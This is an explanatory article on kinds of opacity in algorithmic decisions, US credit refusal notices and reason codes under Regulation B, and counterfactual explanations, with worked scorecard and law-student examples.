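# Types of opacity in algorithmic decision systems and what explanations do about each

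## Four reasons why an algorithm's decision can be hard to understand

Banks, employers, insurers and welfare offices use algorithms to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or an insurance policy, and who is investigated for fraud. The people affected often cannot find out how a decision was made, and sometimes the staff who run the system cannot either. Researchers use the word "opacity" for any condition that keeps a person from understanding how or why an algorithm reached a decision. A remedy for one such condition can leave the others in place. For example, if a city publishes its software's source code, the code is no longer secret, but only programmers can understand it.

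Many of these systems use machine learning, which derives rules from past cases instead of having a programmer write them. A lender that wants to predict default starts with records of old loans. Each record lists features (input variables such as income or length of residence) and whether the loan was repaid. A learning algorithm starts with a provisional formula, compares its predictions with the recorded outcomes, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the formula until it makes few errors. Developers then test the formula on loans they had set aside, and if it does well, they have a model. The model turns a new applicant's features into a score, such as a 45 percent likelihood of default. The lender turns that score into a decision by setting a cut-off, which is a policy choice. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, imagine one creditor that automatically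 rejects everyone above 50 percent and a credit union that sends everyone between 40 and 60 percent to a loan officer. If both used the same model, an applicant who scored 45 percent would pass at the creditor but go to a loan officer at the credit union.

### Secrecy and expertise

Many later classifications start from Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which deals with systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, card-fraud detection, search engines and credit scoring. Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in order to match each to the measures, technical or otherwise, that could prevent harm. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third arises from machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they operate, and can make a system hard to understand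 even for someone who has the code and can read it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends Burrell's scheme to six types for AI governance, including one that arises when a company regulates itself.

Selbst and Barocas, a legal scholar and an information scientist, kept secrecy and technical illiteracy but replaced the remaining form with inscrutability and nonintuitiveness, two properties that earlier writers had conflated. They also divided secrecy into two situations. In the first, a person doesn't know that a scoring system exists, which is common where companies score consumers on behalf of other businesses. In the second, the person knows the system exists but not how it works. Selbst and Barocas use "opacity" only for this second situation, a narrower use than Burrell's. Firms defend withholding details by arguing that the method is a trade secret, or that applicants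 who knew it would game it by changing their inputs without becoming better risks. The gaming argument is weaker than it looks because sometimes the only way to appear reliable is to become reliable, and Selbst and Barocas doubt that "gaming" is the right word for that.

An expertise barrier can remain even after a firm discloses everything. Source code means little to an applicant who cannot program, and even one with some programming training may not understand it. But the barrier depends on the reader, since an applicant can consult a specialist and a regulator can employ several. Neither secrecy nor the expertise barrier is unique to algorithms. A committee of loan officers can also keep its criteria secret.

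### Inscrutability

Inscrutability means that an algorithm's rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that even an expert with full access cannot follow them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly argues that people with the expertise to understand a model in principle may fail in practice because it has more connections and weights than anyone could go through.

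Selbst and Barocas tie this kind of complexity to four mathematical properties.

| Property | A rule that is easy to follow | A rule that is harder to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity: the score changes at a constant rate | Every extra $1,000 of income adds 2 points | The penalty doubles with each missed payment: 2, 4, 8, 16 points |
| Monotonicity: the score moves in one direction only | More savings never lower the score | The score rises up to the third credit card, falls until the sixth, then rises again |
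| Continuity: a small change in the input makes a small change in the score | Each day of delay in paying a bill costs 1 point | The first 29 days of delay cost nothing and the 30th costs 40 points |
| Dimensionality: the number of features | Two features, which fit on a sheet of graph paper | 500 features |

People understand a rule largely by using cases they know to predict ones they don't. If the rule is linear, they can see how much one step changes the result and expect the same change from every step of equal size. If it is monotonic, they at least know the direction of the change, which is one reason creditors often force their models to be monotonic. If it is discontinuous, the result can jump at a point they couldn't have predicted from the cases they know. Dimensionality, the number of features, adds to the difficulty because features can interact. Five features form 10 pairs,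 and 500 form 124,750. A model can be easy to understand in one of these respects and hard in another. The doubling penalty in the table is monotonic but not linear, and a linear formula with 500 features is still too long for anyone to keep in mind.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton used the term "simulatability" for a person's ability to work out in their head what a model will return for a given input. The term refers to understanding the model as a whole. Lipton used "decomposability" for understanding its parts and "algorithmic transparency" for understanding the training algorithm. Selbst and Barocas consider a model inscrutable when people can no longer simulate it. They allow for partial simulation, where someone can say how a higher income would change the score but could not compute the score.

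Designers can make a model simulatable, meaning simple enough for a person to work through mentally. A decision tree, for example, is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) capped tree depth so that a person could still take in the whole model. Simple parts don't guarantee simulatability, however, because nobody can work through a very large number of simple rules mentally, as *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out.

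Simulatability is a limited measure of understanding. Selbst and Barocas themselves call it "remarkably flat and functional", since a person who can predict every output may have no idea why the model behaves that way. It also doesn't account for features that have no human meaning, such as the visual patterns an image-recognition network learns. Selbst and Barocas set that problem aside because experts in credit and similar fields usually choose the features by hand, but this assumption fails for systems that take in raw text or images.

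### Nonintuitiveness

A decision is nonintuitive, rather than inscrutable, when the statistical relationship behind it is plain but nobody can give a sensible account of why it holds. Selbst and Barocas take an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who in 2012 announced "the age of the impossible-to-understand reason", in which marketers know what style of shoe to advertise to a person from the fruit that person eats for breakfast. Such a rule would be short and easy to state, but there would be no explanation of how the fruit is connected with the shoes.

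The two authors deliberately chose "nonintuitive" for relationships about which intuition has nothing to offer in either direction. To them, "unintuitive" suggests a result that people would not expect but would easily understand once somebody explained it. "Counterintuitive" suggests the opposite of what people expected, which presupposes an expectation, and few people have any about breakfast fruit and footwear.

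Critics often fault machine learning for relying on mere correlation, but Selbst and Barocas think their real objection is to particular correlations that fit no familiar story. Models of causes can be just as puzzling, because human behavior has many causes, including mood and hours of sleep, and a careful experiment can find a causal link as odd as anything in old loan records. A causal model might predict more reliably, but that does little for people who refuse to accept accuracy as a justification. Expecting a correlation to fit a familiar story is comparable to the social scientists' standard of face validity, under which they give more credit to a measure that fits what they already know. The familiar story can be wrong, so failing this standard is a reason to suspect a rule, not proof that the rule is wrong. Developers will keep finding such rules, because machine learning is attractive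 partly for revealing relationships that people would have missed.

### Two imaginary lenders

Suppose a lender discovers that footwear predicts repayment and adopts three rules. It refuses applicants whose last pair of shoes was suede, approves those whose shoes were not suede and had laces, and approves the rest only if the soles were white. Anyone can apply this model after one reading and work out, for example, that an applicant in laced leather brogues gets the loan. Suppose also that the rules remain accurate on thousands of loans that the developers had set aside for testing. Still, nobody at the company can explain why applicants with suede shoes default more often. The cause may be a hidden factor, and the rules don't show whether it is something innocent or membership of a group that the law protects from discrimination.

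A rival lender uses 500 decision trees whose only inputs are income and payment history. Each tree applies up to six tests to the applicant's file, such as whether annual income exceeds $31,400 or whether the last missed payment was more than 14 months ago. The results lead to one of up to 64 "leaves", each of which holds a small number, and the applicant's score is the sum of the numbers from all 500 trees. A clerk scoring one applicant by hand would need to make up to 3,000 comparisons and add 500 numbers, and would learn only how the model treats that applicant. Each step is simple, and the inputs seem reasonable because it is easy to think of reasons why people who have missed payments might miss more, but the model as a whole has up to 32,000 leaves.

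Only the inputs of the rival's model are known to be sensible. Somewhere among its 32,000 leaves there could be a region where applicants with a clean record lose points for earning more, and neither the lender nor a regulator would notice by looking. Selbst and Barocas therefore treat readability as a precondition for judgment, because people cannot call a model's rules reasonable or absurd before they can tell what the rules are. Rules that people can read may still make no sense to them, as with a rule about suede. Published work on readable models can obscure this. In the research on predicting reoffending that Selbst and Barocas cite, the modelers chose from the start to use only features with an obvious link to the outcome. Their models make sense because of that choice, not because they are readable.

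### What an explanation can describe

The suede lender could give an outcome-based explanation, such as "refused because of suede shoes", which states the facts that mattered to one decision and omits the rules. It could also give a logic-based explanation, which describes some or all of the rules that govern every decision, in this case the three rules. American credit law requires outcome-based explanations, while Selbst and Barocas read European data-protection law as requiring logic-based ones. The distinction is not sharp, because someone who has the complete rules and their own data can work out why they were refused. Inferring the rules from one decision is risky, because an applicant who learns that one fact was decisive will tend to assume that it counts the same way for everybody, and in a complex model it may not.

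Computer scientists have developed ways to explain models like the rival's without reading their rules. A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, for example that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of $34,000 instead of $31,000. A surrogate explanation is a simpler model that imitates the complex one, either for cases similar to a particular one or for all cases. Counterfactuals are outcome-based explanations, and a surrogate for the whole model is an approximate logic-based explanation.

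A process explanation is an account of how and why the developers built the model as they did. Selbst and Barocas want it to cover the values and constraints behind the project, how these affected the model, and how staff use the scores. A lender that wants to minimize defaults will train its model toward a different target than one that wants to maximize profit. Developers also choose the past cases, the labels, the features, the treatment of outliers and the learning algorithm, and most of these choices are not visible in the finished rules. Suppose the suede lender's records show either that the team first built a model without shoes and that adding them narrowed the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants, or only that shoe data was cheap. In both cases the link between suede and default remains unexplained, but a court can now accept or reject the lender's reason for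 using shoe data. Selbst and Barocas work through a similar case involving social media data. They concede that some models will be hard to judge even with full records.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that people exaggerate how much technical opacity prevents useful disclosure. An organization can explain the process by publishing a system's objective and training data, even if nobody can follow the resulting rules. It also has a motive to claim that the system is inscrutable, since this can shield it from accountability, so outsiders should not take such claims at face value. The argument is strongest for process explanations, because the training data and objective would not tell a refused applicant which of the 32,000 leaves led to the refusal.

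### Later ways of dividing opacity

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, instead classify opacity by whether it can be removed. Accidental opacity comes from poor documentation, bad interfaces or institutional secrecy, and better practice removes it. "Per se" opacity is intrinsic to complex models, and organizations can only manage it. This division helps in deciding what to fix first, but it counts both an undocumented form letter and a trade secret as accidental.

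*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes types of opacity by who lacks knowledge. Under shallow opacity, the affected people do not know what the system does, although the institution could find out, as when a bank says only that "the system has decided". Under standard opacity, or the black box, the analysts do not know either. These types correspond roughly to secrecy and inscrutability. Deep opacity concerns what a body of data might reveal to future methods or in combination with other data, which even a perfect expert cannot know in advance. It has no counterpart among the four kinds and is easily mistaken for a worse black box. For example, organizations have released databases they believed were anonymous, and somebody then found a way to identify the people in them. This is more a problem for privacy and informed consent than for a refused borrower. Müller does not treat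 nonintuitiveness as a separate type, but holds that a person who asks "why?" about a rejected application wants a causal account and also a justification, which a readable rule about suede does not provide.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish between a finished model and its training. Prediction opacity is ignorance of which real-world patterns the model has encoded. Learning opacity is a lack of understanding of how training unfolds. Similar splits go back at least to 2022, as a list in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) makes clear. The argument of Stein and Raidl concerns neural networks, models made of many simple connected units, in which an adjustable number, or weight, governs each connection. They trace learning opacity to three features of training:

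- Training is sensitive to the method by which developers draw the starting weights. In one experiment that they cite, a network learned its task with one method and failed to with another.
- There is feedback. Each small correction to one weight depends on the current values of all the others, and in turn affects their next corrections.
- Training is sensitive to the data and to the order in which the examples arrive. In another experiment, a change to a single training image, too slight for the eye to see, reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

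This opacity remains even with full access. Researchers have the code, the data and the settings, which together describe the training completely, but they still often cannot tell what a given choice will do until they run the training. The developers of a neural network can therefore give a process explanation that covers every choice and the reason for it, and still be unable to say why those choices led to the rules the network learned. Stein and Raidl suspect that other learning methods have the same problem, but they argue this only for neural networks. The problem hardly arises with a short linear formula, because training usually has one best answer.

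## Credit scorecards and the reasons given to refused applicants

American lenders used short formulas called credit scorecards long before machine learning became common. A scorecard gives points for each fact about an applicant, such as years at the current address, and adds them up. The lender refuses anyone whose total falls below a cut-off. A clerk could score an applicant in a minute, but applicants did not see the table of points, and until the mid-1970s federal law gave them no automatic right to learn why a lender had refused them.

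### How American law came to require reasons

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 let people see their credit reports and required the companies that compile them to have procedures for accuracy and disputes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 regulated credit decisions themselves, and at first barred discrimination by sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, national origin and other grounds, and required creditors to give refused applicants a statement of specific reasons, known as an adverse action notice. Creditors must also provide one when they close an account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit.

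The Federal Reserve Board put the act into effect through Regulation B, which requires the notice to be specific and indicate the principal reasons. A lender cannot meet this requirement by writing that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that the refusal followed internal policy. The regulation comes with a sample form, a checklist of 24 entries that includes "length of employment" and "no credit file" and ends with a blank for other reasons. These short standard phrases are called reason codes. According to Selbst and Barocas, most creditors keep to the phrases on the form because using it properly counts as compliance.

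Selbst and Barocas find three purposes behind the notices: to tell people that a creditor has acted against them, to teach them how they might do better, and to prevent discrimination. A 1976 Senate report argued that applicants would benefit from learning, for example, that a recent change of job had counted against them, and that creditors who knew they had to explain themselves would be discouraged from discriminating. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is now responsible for Regulation B, notes in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that applicants could also correct a creditor who had acted on wrong information.

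How much an applicant learns from a refusal notice depends on how the reason is worded. The legal scholar Winnie Taylor observed in *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement* (1980) that an applicant who reads "no credit file" or "unable to verify income" can see what to do, but that "length of employment" is harder to act on. A reason can also be too broad. In *Higgins v. J.C. Penney, Inc.* (1986), an applicant complained that "type of credit reference" did not adequately tell her that the problem was her lack of a major bank card or gasoline card.

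### From points to reason codes

A lender gets reason codes from a scorecard by working out where the applicant lost points. The example below uses five features from an old American scorecard, with their original points. The applicant, the averages and the cut-off of 60 are hypothetical.

| Feature | Applicant's answer | Points | Highest possible | Average among applicants who narrowly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
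| Age of car | 3 to 4 years | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Bank accounts | Checking only | 2 | 15 | 9 |
| Finance company reference | None | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Major credit cards | One | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| Debt relative to income | 6 to 15 percent | 20 | 41 | 20 |
| Total | | 55 | 102 | 61 |

The applicant is five points short. If the lender compares the applicant's points on each feature with the highest possible, the largest losses are on debt (21 points), bank accounts (13), credit cards (10) and age of car (3), and the notice lists them in that order.

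The official commentary on Regulation B gives as an example, without requiring it, a method that compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. By that method the reasons are bank accounts (7 points below the average) and credit cards (3 below). Debt is no longer a reason, because this applicant did as well on it as people who narrowly passed. The commentary allows other methods if they give substantially similar results, which the first method might not do here. The two lists differ because the first method compares the applicant with a perfect candidate and the second with a barely acceptable one. The applicant could not learn from the notice which comparison the lender had made.

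### Why lenders make their rules run in one direction

An applicant can lose points on the scorecard by paying off part of their debt. An applicant with no debts gets 41 points, one whose debts are 1 to 5 percent of income gets 16, one with 6 to 15 percent gets 20, and anyone above that gets none. Suppose the applicant in the example receives the code "excessive obligations in relation to income" and pays off most of the debt, reducing it to 4 percent of income. The code was accurate, but the obvious response to it lowers the score from 55 to 51.

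A scoring rule is monotonic in debt if paying some off never lowers the score when nothing else changes. A reason code about debt can then only mean too much debt. The lender also knows which end of the scale is best, so it has a natural point from which to measure lost points. To make a scorecard monotonic, the developer can merge the two middle bands and give both, say, 18 points, so that the sequence becomes 41, 18, 0. For models built from decision trees, training software can reject any branch that would move the prediction the wrong way.

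The merged rule loses some accuracy if the dip in the original data was real. Monotonicity also fixes only the direction of the effect, not its size. Under the merged rule, an applicant who cut debt from 15 percent of income to 1 percent would gain nothing, and could not have learned that from the reason code.

### Taylor's two scorecards

Taylor used an imaginary scorecard and a real one, both of which Selbst and Barocas retell, to show that an accurate list of reasons may convey little. The imaginary one has eight features, including occupation, whether the applicant owns or rents, and whether there is a telephone at home. If an applicant finishes one point short and could have scored higher on all eight, one more point on any of them would have reversed the decision, so every feature is a principal reason.

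The Federal Reserve Board wanted lenders to disclose all the principal reasons but thought that more than four were unlikely to help. A lender that listed four of the eight features could choose among 70 different sets. The applicant would not learn from any of them that the other four features were just as decisive, that only one point was missing, or that a single change would have been enough. Someone who fell 50 points short could receive the same notice. The lender could rank the features by points lost, but when the applicant was only one point short, the largest loss mattered no more than the smallest. Methods that look for counterfactual explanations have the same problem when any of several changes would have reversed a decision.

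In the real scorecard, applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points for length of residence. Those with six months to one year and five months got 30, and those with one and a half years to three years and five months got 27. The score did not return to 39 until an applicant had lived there for seven and a half years.

An applicant who has lived at the same address for two years gets 12 fewer points than a five-month resident and must wait another five and a half years to catch up. If this applicant receives the code "length of residence", the natural reading is that two years is too short and that staying put will help. The code doesn't show that a shorter stay would also have earned more points, or how much longer the applicant would have to stay. Someone refused at five months for other reasons will lose nine points by waiting two months to reapply.

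Selbst and Barocas point out that a simple account of such a system would omit too much, while a complete one would probably overwhelm the applicant. That is true of the scorecard as a whole, which was complex in all four of the mathematical respects they identify. The points for residence, though, take only a few lines, and an applicant who read them would still wonder why the lender trusted a newcomer more than a resident of two years. People who have just moved may have recently passed a landlord's checks, or the pattern may have arisen by chance in a small sample. The points don't show the reason. A rule can therefore be nonintuitive even in a system that a clerk works with pencil and paper.

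Under Regulation B's official commentary, which the CFPB quotes in its 2022 circular, the notice can name a factor without explaining how or why it hurt the applicant's chances. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even though the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The notice reduces secrecy about which facts counted, but the law deliberately does not require the lender to justify using them.

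### Reason codes from machine-learning models

In 2018 Selbst and Barocas thought that modern credit models avoided the complexity of Taylor's real scorecard, probably because lenders had to write these notices. The models tended to rely on features with an obvious link to default, such as past payment history. By 2022 the CFPB was concerned about lenders whose models were so complex that it was difficult or impossible to identify the reasons for a refusal.

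Such a lender has no table of points to consult. It can instead use a post-hoc method, which tests a finished model from outside. A common approach is to pick a reference applicant with a good score, replace that person's features one by one with those of the refused applicant, and record how much the score falls at each step. The difficulty is that features interact. Suppose a model produces these scores:

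| Missed payment | High card balance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 80 |
| Yes | No | 75 |
| No | Yes | 65 |
| Yes | Yes | 40 |

A refused applicant with both problems is 40 points below the reference. If the software adds the missed payment first, that lowers the score by 5 points and the card balance then takes off another 35, so the balance is the principal reason. If it adds the balance first, that lowers the score by 15 points and the missed payment then takes off another 25, so the missed payment is the principal reason. The Shapley value, a widely used technique, averages the results over every possible order, which here assigns 15 points to the missed payment and 25 to the balance. Twenty features can be added in more than two quintillion orders, so programs use shortcuts or estimates.

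The averages add up to the full 40 points, but they differ from what the applicant would gain by changing one feature. Removing the missed payment alone would raise this applicant's score by 25 points, not 15, and lowering the balance alone would raise it by 35, not 25. These differences arise even though the model is monotonic. The averages also depend on the lender's choice of reference applicant, as the scorecard's results did. The lender must then match features to phrases, and if a dozen features describe card use in slightly different ways, it must decide whether they count as one reason or several.

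In a note to its 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that creditors who use them must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. Lenders seldom publish their methods, so outsiders know more about what these techniques can do than about how accurately the notices sent to applicants reflect the lenders' models.

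The circular's main point was that a creditor cannot use the complexity of its method, or its own failure to understand it, as a defense. It may not use a complex algorithm at all if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with creditors who tick the closest phrase on the sample form. If a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, the CFPB wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the creditor believes that the profession matters because it affects future earnings. If a creditor cuts a credit line because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the creditor should tell the customer, for instance, what type of business was involved. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission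 alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and night clubs.

In its 2023 circular, the CFPB acknowledged that some of the newer data have no intuitive connection with repayment. It reasoned that because creditors need not explain the connection, it may be all the more important that they name the factor precisely. A customer who reads "purchases at night clubs" rather than "purchasing history" at least has something definite to object to, but still does not learn whether the connection with repayment is real or why it exists.

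### The withdrawal of the circulars

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), counted 67 in all. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB gave three reasons: it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on nonbinding guidance. It also stated that many of its past documents had gone beyond the law, but did not identify either circular as one of them. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but both circulars were still on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list in June 2026.

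The withdrawal has less practical effect than it may seem, because the circulars never created duties of their own and much of their content was quoted from the regulation and its official commentary, which remain. The commentary on the sample form, for example, provides that a creditor does not comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". Neither the act nor the regulation makes an exception for complex models. The withdrawal did remove the CFPB's explicit statement that a black box is no defense, along with its worked examples about professions and shopping. NCLC advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court, but judges do not have to follow them, and the CFPB has said it will not prioritize enforcing them.

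The Fair Credit Reporting Act has a separate notice requirement that also covers employers, landlords and insurers who act on a consumer report. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. A lender cannot simply copy these factors into its own notice, because they explain the score but not necessarily the lender's decision. For example, a lender may refuse an applicant with a good credit score because its own model includes other factors.

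### What a notice reveals about discrimination

Notices are weakest at their third purpose. They make crude discrimination riskier, since a lender that refused people because of their race would have to lie about its reasons. But as Selbst and Barocas point out, a lender could discriminate through a proxy, a feature that carries information about race or another protected characteristic, and still list that feature honestly. For example, if length of residence were such a proxy, it would still be a true and complete reason code.

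A scorecard can also harm a protected group without anyone intending it, which lawyers call disparate impact. Under the usual test, a neutral rule that falls disproportionately on a protected group is unlawful unless the decision maker has a legitimate business reason for it and no equally effective, less discriminatory alternative exists. Suppose the rule on residence leads a lender to refuse 40 percent of Black applicants and 20 percent of white ones. Every refused applicant may receive the same code. Applicants see only their own outcome and none of the rules, so they cannot calculate the refusal rates or check the points for bias. Even the full table of points would not be enough, because a court also has to ask why the lender built the scorecard that way and what else it could have used, which requires a process explanation.

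Outside mortgage lending, statistics by race are often missing altogether, partly because Regulation B restricts their collection. Taylor (2012) called this "the missing data problem" in *Proving Racial Discrimination and Monitoring Fair Lending Compliance*. A lawsuit against Amoco Oil shows the difference between challenging the reasons given for a refusal and proving discrimination. Amoco had refused a gasoline credit card to a white woman who lived in a mostly non-white part of Atlanta. In 1979 a federal court held that one of its stated reasons, "type of bank references", was not specific enough, which a court can decide from the notice alone. Her claim of racial discrimination went to trial in 1980, and she lost.

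The CFPB has since moved to end claims of disparate impact under the act. Its rule of April 22, 2026, effective July 21, removes the test of a policy's effects from Regulation B. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, but it does not change the notice requirements. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency has taken the position that the act does not allow disparate impact liability. The agency adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. It argues, in KPMG's summary (2026), that the words "on the basis of" in the act do not refer to an action's effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B) Proposed Rule*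 (2025) had urged the CFPB to keep the regulation as it was.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the CFPB's new reading. When Selbst and Barocas wrote in 2018, the Supreme Court had not decided the issue, but most federal appeals courts that had considered it had allowed disparate-impact claims. An applicant who suspects that a lender's scorecard has a disparate impact still needs evidence about other applicants, which the notice does not contain. The applicant now also needs a court willing to disagree with the CFPB.

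## The smallest change that would alter a decision: counterfactuals for law students and diabetes patients

An American lender can refuse a loan for "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" without stating what income would have been enough. A counterfactual explanation supplies the figure. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who learns that the lender refused a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have offered it at £45,000. They wrote during a dispute over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They thought it did not, and proposed that organizations should offer counterfactuals anyway, for favorable and unfavorable decisions alike. (The EU's highest court has since treated statements of this kind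 as one possible way to explain a decision.)

The proposal aimed to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better one. The applicant in the example learns that income counted. If the lender has the wrong income on file, the applicant can object, and if the figure is right, the applicant can judge whether an expected pay rise makes it worth applying again. Researchers now use "recourse" for a person's ability to get a better decision later by changing something they control, and "contestation" for a person's demand that someone review or revoke a past decision.

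Wachter and colleagues took the idea from philosophical work on knowledge. When someone would stop believing one thing if another were false, the second explains the belief, even if the belief is unfounded. In their example, a person trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. That trust may vanish if the birthday were different, but this is no evidence that star signs affect honesty. A counterfactual about a model likewise describes how the model behaves, whether or not the pattern behind it makes sense.

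### How a program finds the change

Training adjusts a model's weights to fit past cases. To find a counterfactual, a program holds the weights fixed and instead adjusts one person's data until the model returns the desired score. It searches for the altered data that make this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the person's actual data, and x′ is the altered version.
- f is the trained model, so f(x′) is its score for the altered data.
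- y′ is the target score, such as a lender's cut-off.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the actual and the altered data.
- λ (lambda) is a number that sets how heavily a missed target counts against a large distance.

Suppose a lender computes a score as 0.05 × income in thousands of pounds − 0.6 × missed payments, and approves anyone with at least 1.5. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and one missed payment scores 0.9. The program can change only income, and £10,000 counts as one unit of distance. With λ at 10, the sum is smallest at an income of £40,000, where the score is 1.4, because going the remaining £2,000 to £42,000 would increase the distance more than it would reduce the penalty. With λ at 100, the sum is smallest at £41,800, where the score is 1.49. The program therefore keeps raising λ and searching again until the score is close enough to 1.5, which requires an income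 of almost exactly £42,000.

For a neural network, the search for the smallest change that would alter a decision can get stuck at a change that is smaller than its neighbors but not the smallest overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore started the search from many random points and kept the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations. Whoever runs the search needs access to the model, but neither they nor the applicant has to understand its weights. A language model can also generate a description of what would have changed its own decision, but that description isn't based on a search.

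The result depends on how the program measures distance. Income in pounds and missed payments are on different scales, so Wachter and colleagues divided the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and added up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here k runs over the features. To calculate the MAD of income, the lender finds the median income, measures how far each person's income is from it, and takes the median of those distances. If five past applicants earned £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £90,000, the median is £30,000, the distances are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £60,000, and the MAD is £10,000. The MAD would be the same if the highest earner had made £50,000. A change in a feature counts as small if that feature varies a lot between people.

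Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce explanations that mention only one or two features. Each step on a feature adds as much to the total as the last, so the program puts the whole change into the feature that raises the score most per unit added. If the program squared the differences instead, the first small step on any feature would add almost nothing, so it would take a small step on each. For this applicant, the result would be about £4,900 more income and 0.59 fewer missed payments.

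### When the smallest change depends on the scale

The applicant could have got the loan with an income of £42,000 or with no missed payment. Which change is smaller depends on how each is scaled. The median absolute deviation (MAD) can't be used to scale missed payments if more than half of past applicants had none, because the formula would then divide by zero. The lender could instead count one missed payment as one unit.

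| Change | Distance if the income scale is £10,000 | Distance if the income scale is £15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| £12,000 more income | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| No missed payment | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the scale for income is £10,000, the explanation cites the missed payment. Raising the scale to £15,000 makes it cite income instead, even though the model, the applicant and the decision are the same. A second lender could use the larger scale just because its past applicants' incomes varied more.

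Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, raise this as one of several objections. In their example, an extra year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. They argue that the spread of the data does not show how much money, effort or time a change would take, and that this differs from person to person. Wachter and colleagues had called their distance measure only a sensible first choice, to be refined for each use. But a lender needs information about applicants' lives to refine it, and usually does not have that information.

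### Law students and diabetes patients

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a dataset of American law students. They trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 20 units each, to predict first-year grades from three features: prior grade average, law school entrance exam (LSAT) score, and race, which the data coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. They chose this dataset partly because models trained on it are known to be biased against Black students. They then asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade, which they set at 0.

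Their first attempt used unscaled squared differences and produced impossible values, such as a race of 0.9 or −0.3 for some students. When the researchers forced race to be either 0 or 1, the program changed the grade averages instead, to values such as −1.6 and 8.4. After they switched to absolute differences scaled by the MAD, all five grade averages stayed the same and the answers became readable.

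| Student | Predicted grade | Actual LSAT | Counterfactual LSAT | Change of race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (white) | 0.17 | 39.0 | 34.0 | None |
| 2 (white) | 0.54 | 48.0 | 32.4 | None |
| 3 (Black) | −0.77 | 28.0 | 33.5 | To white |
| 4 (Black) | −0.83 | 28.5 | 35.8 | To white |
| 5 (white) | −0.57 | 18.3 | 34.9 | None |

The third student's explanation was therefore that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 on the LSAT and been "white". The program had run each search twice, once with each race, and kept the closer answer. For both Black students, reaching the average without changing race would have required a larger change by the program's measure. This is direct evidence that the network used race. The white students' explanations do not mention race, although the same network scored them. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves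 a protected characteristic unchanged does not show that the characteristic was irrelevant, since it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

Their second dataset covers diabetes risk in women of Pima Native American heritage. A similar network took eight features, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and returned a risk between 0 and 1. The researchers looked for changes that would give each woman a risk of 0.5, and kept every value within the range in the data. The first woman would have had a score of 0.51 with a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3, and the second with a level of 169.5. The third would have needed both a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5.

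Wachter and colleagues compare these statements to a doctor's warning that a body mass index above 40 brings a greater risk of ill health. The statements are harder to use than that warning because they omit the patient's current values, so a woman who doesn't know her insulin level cannot tell whether 154.3 would be an improvement. She also cannot simply decide to change her insulin level, since it is a test result.

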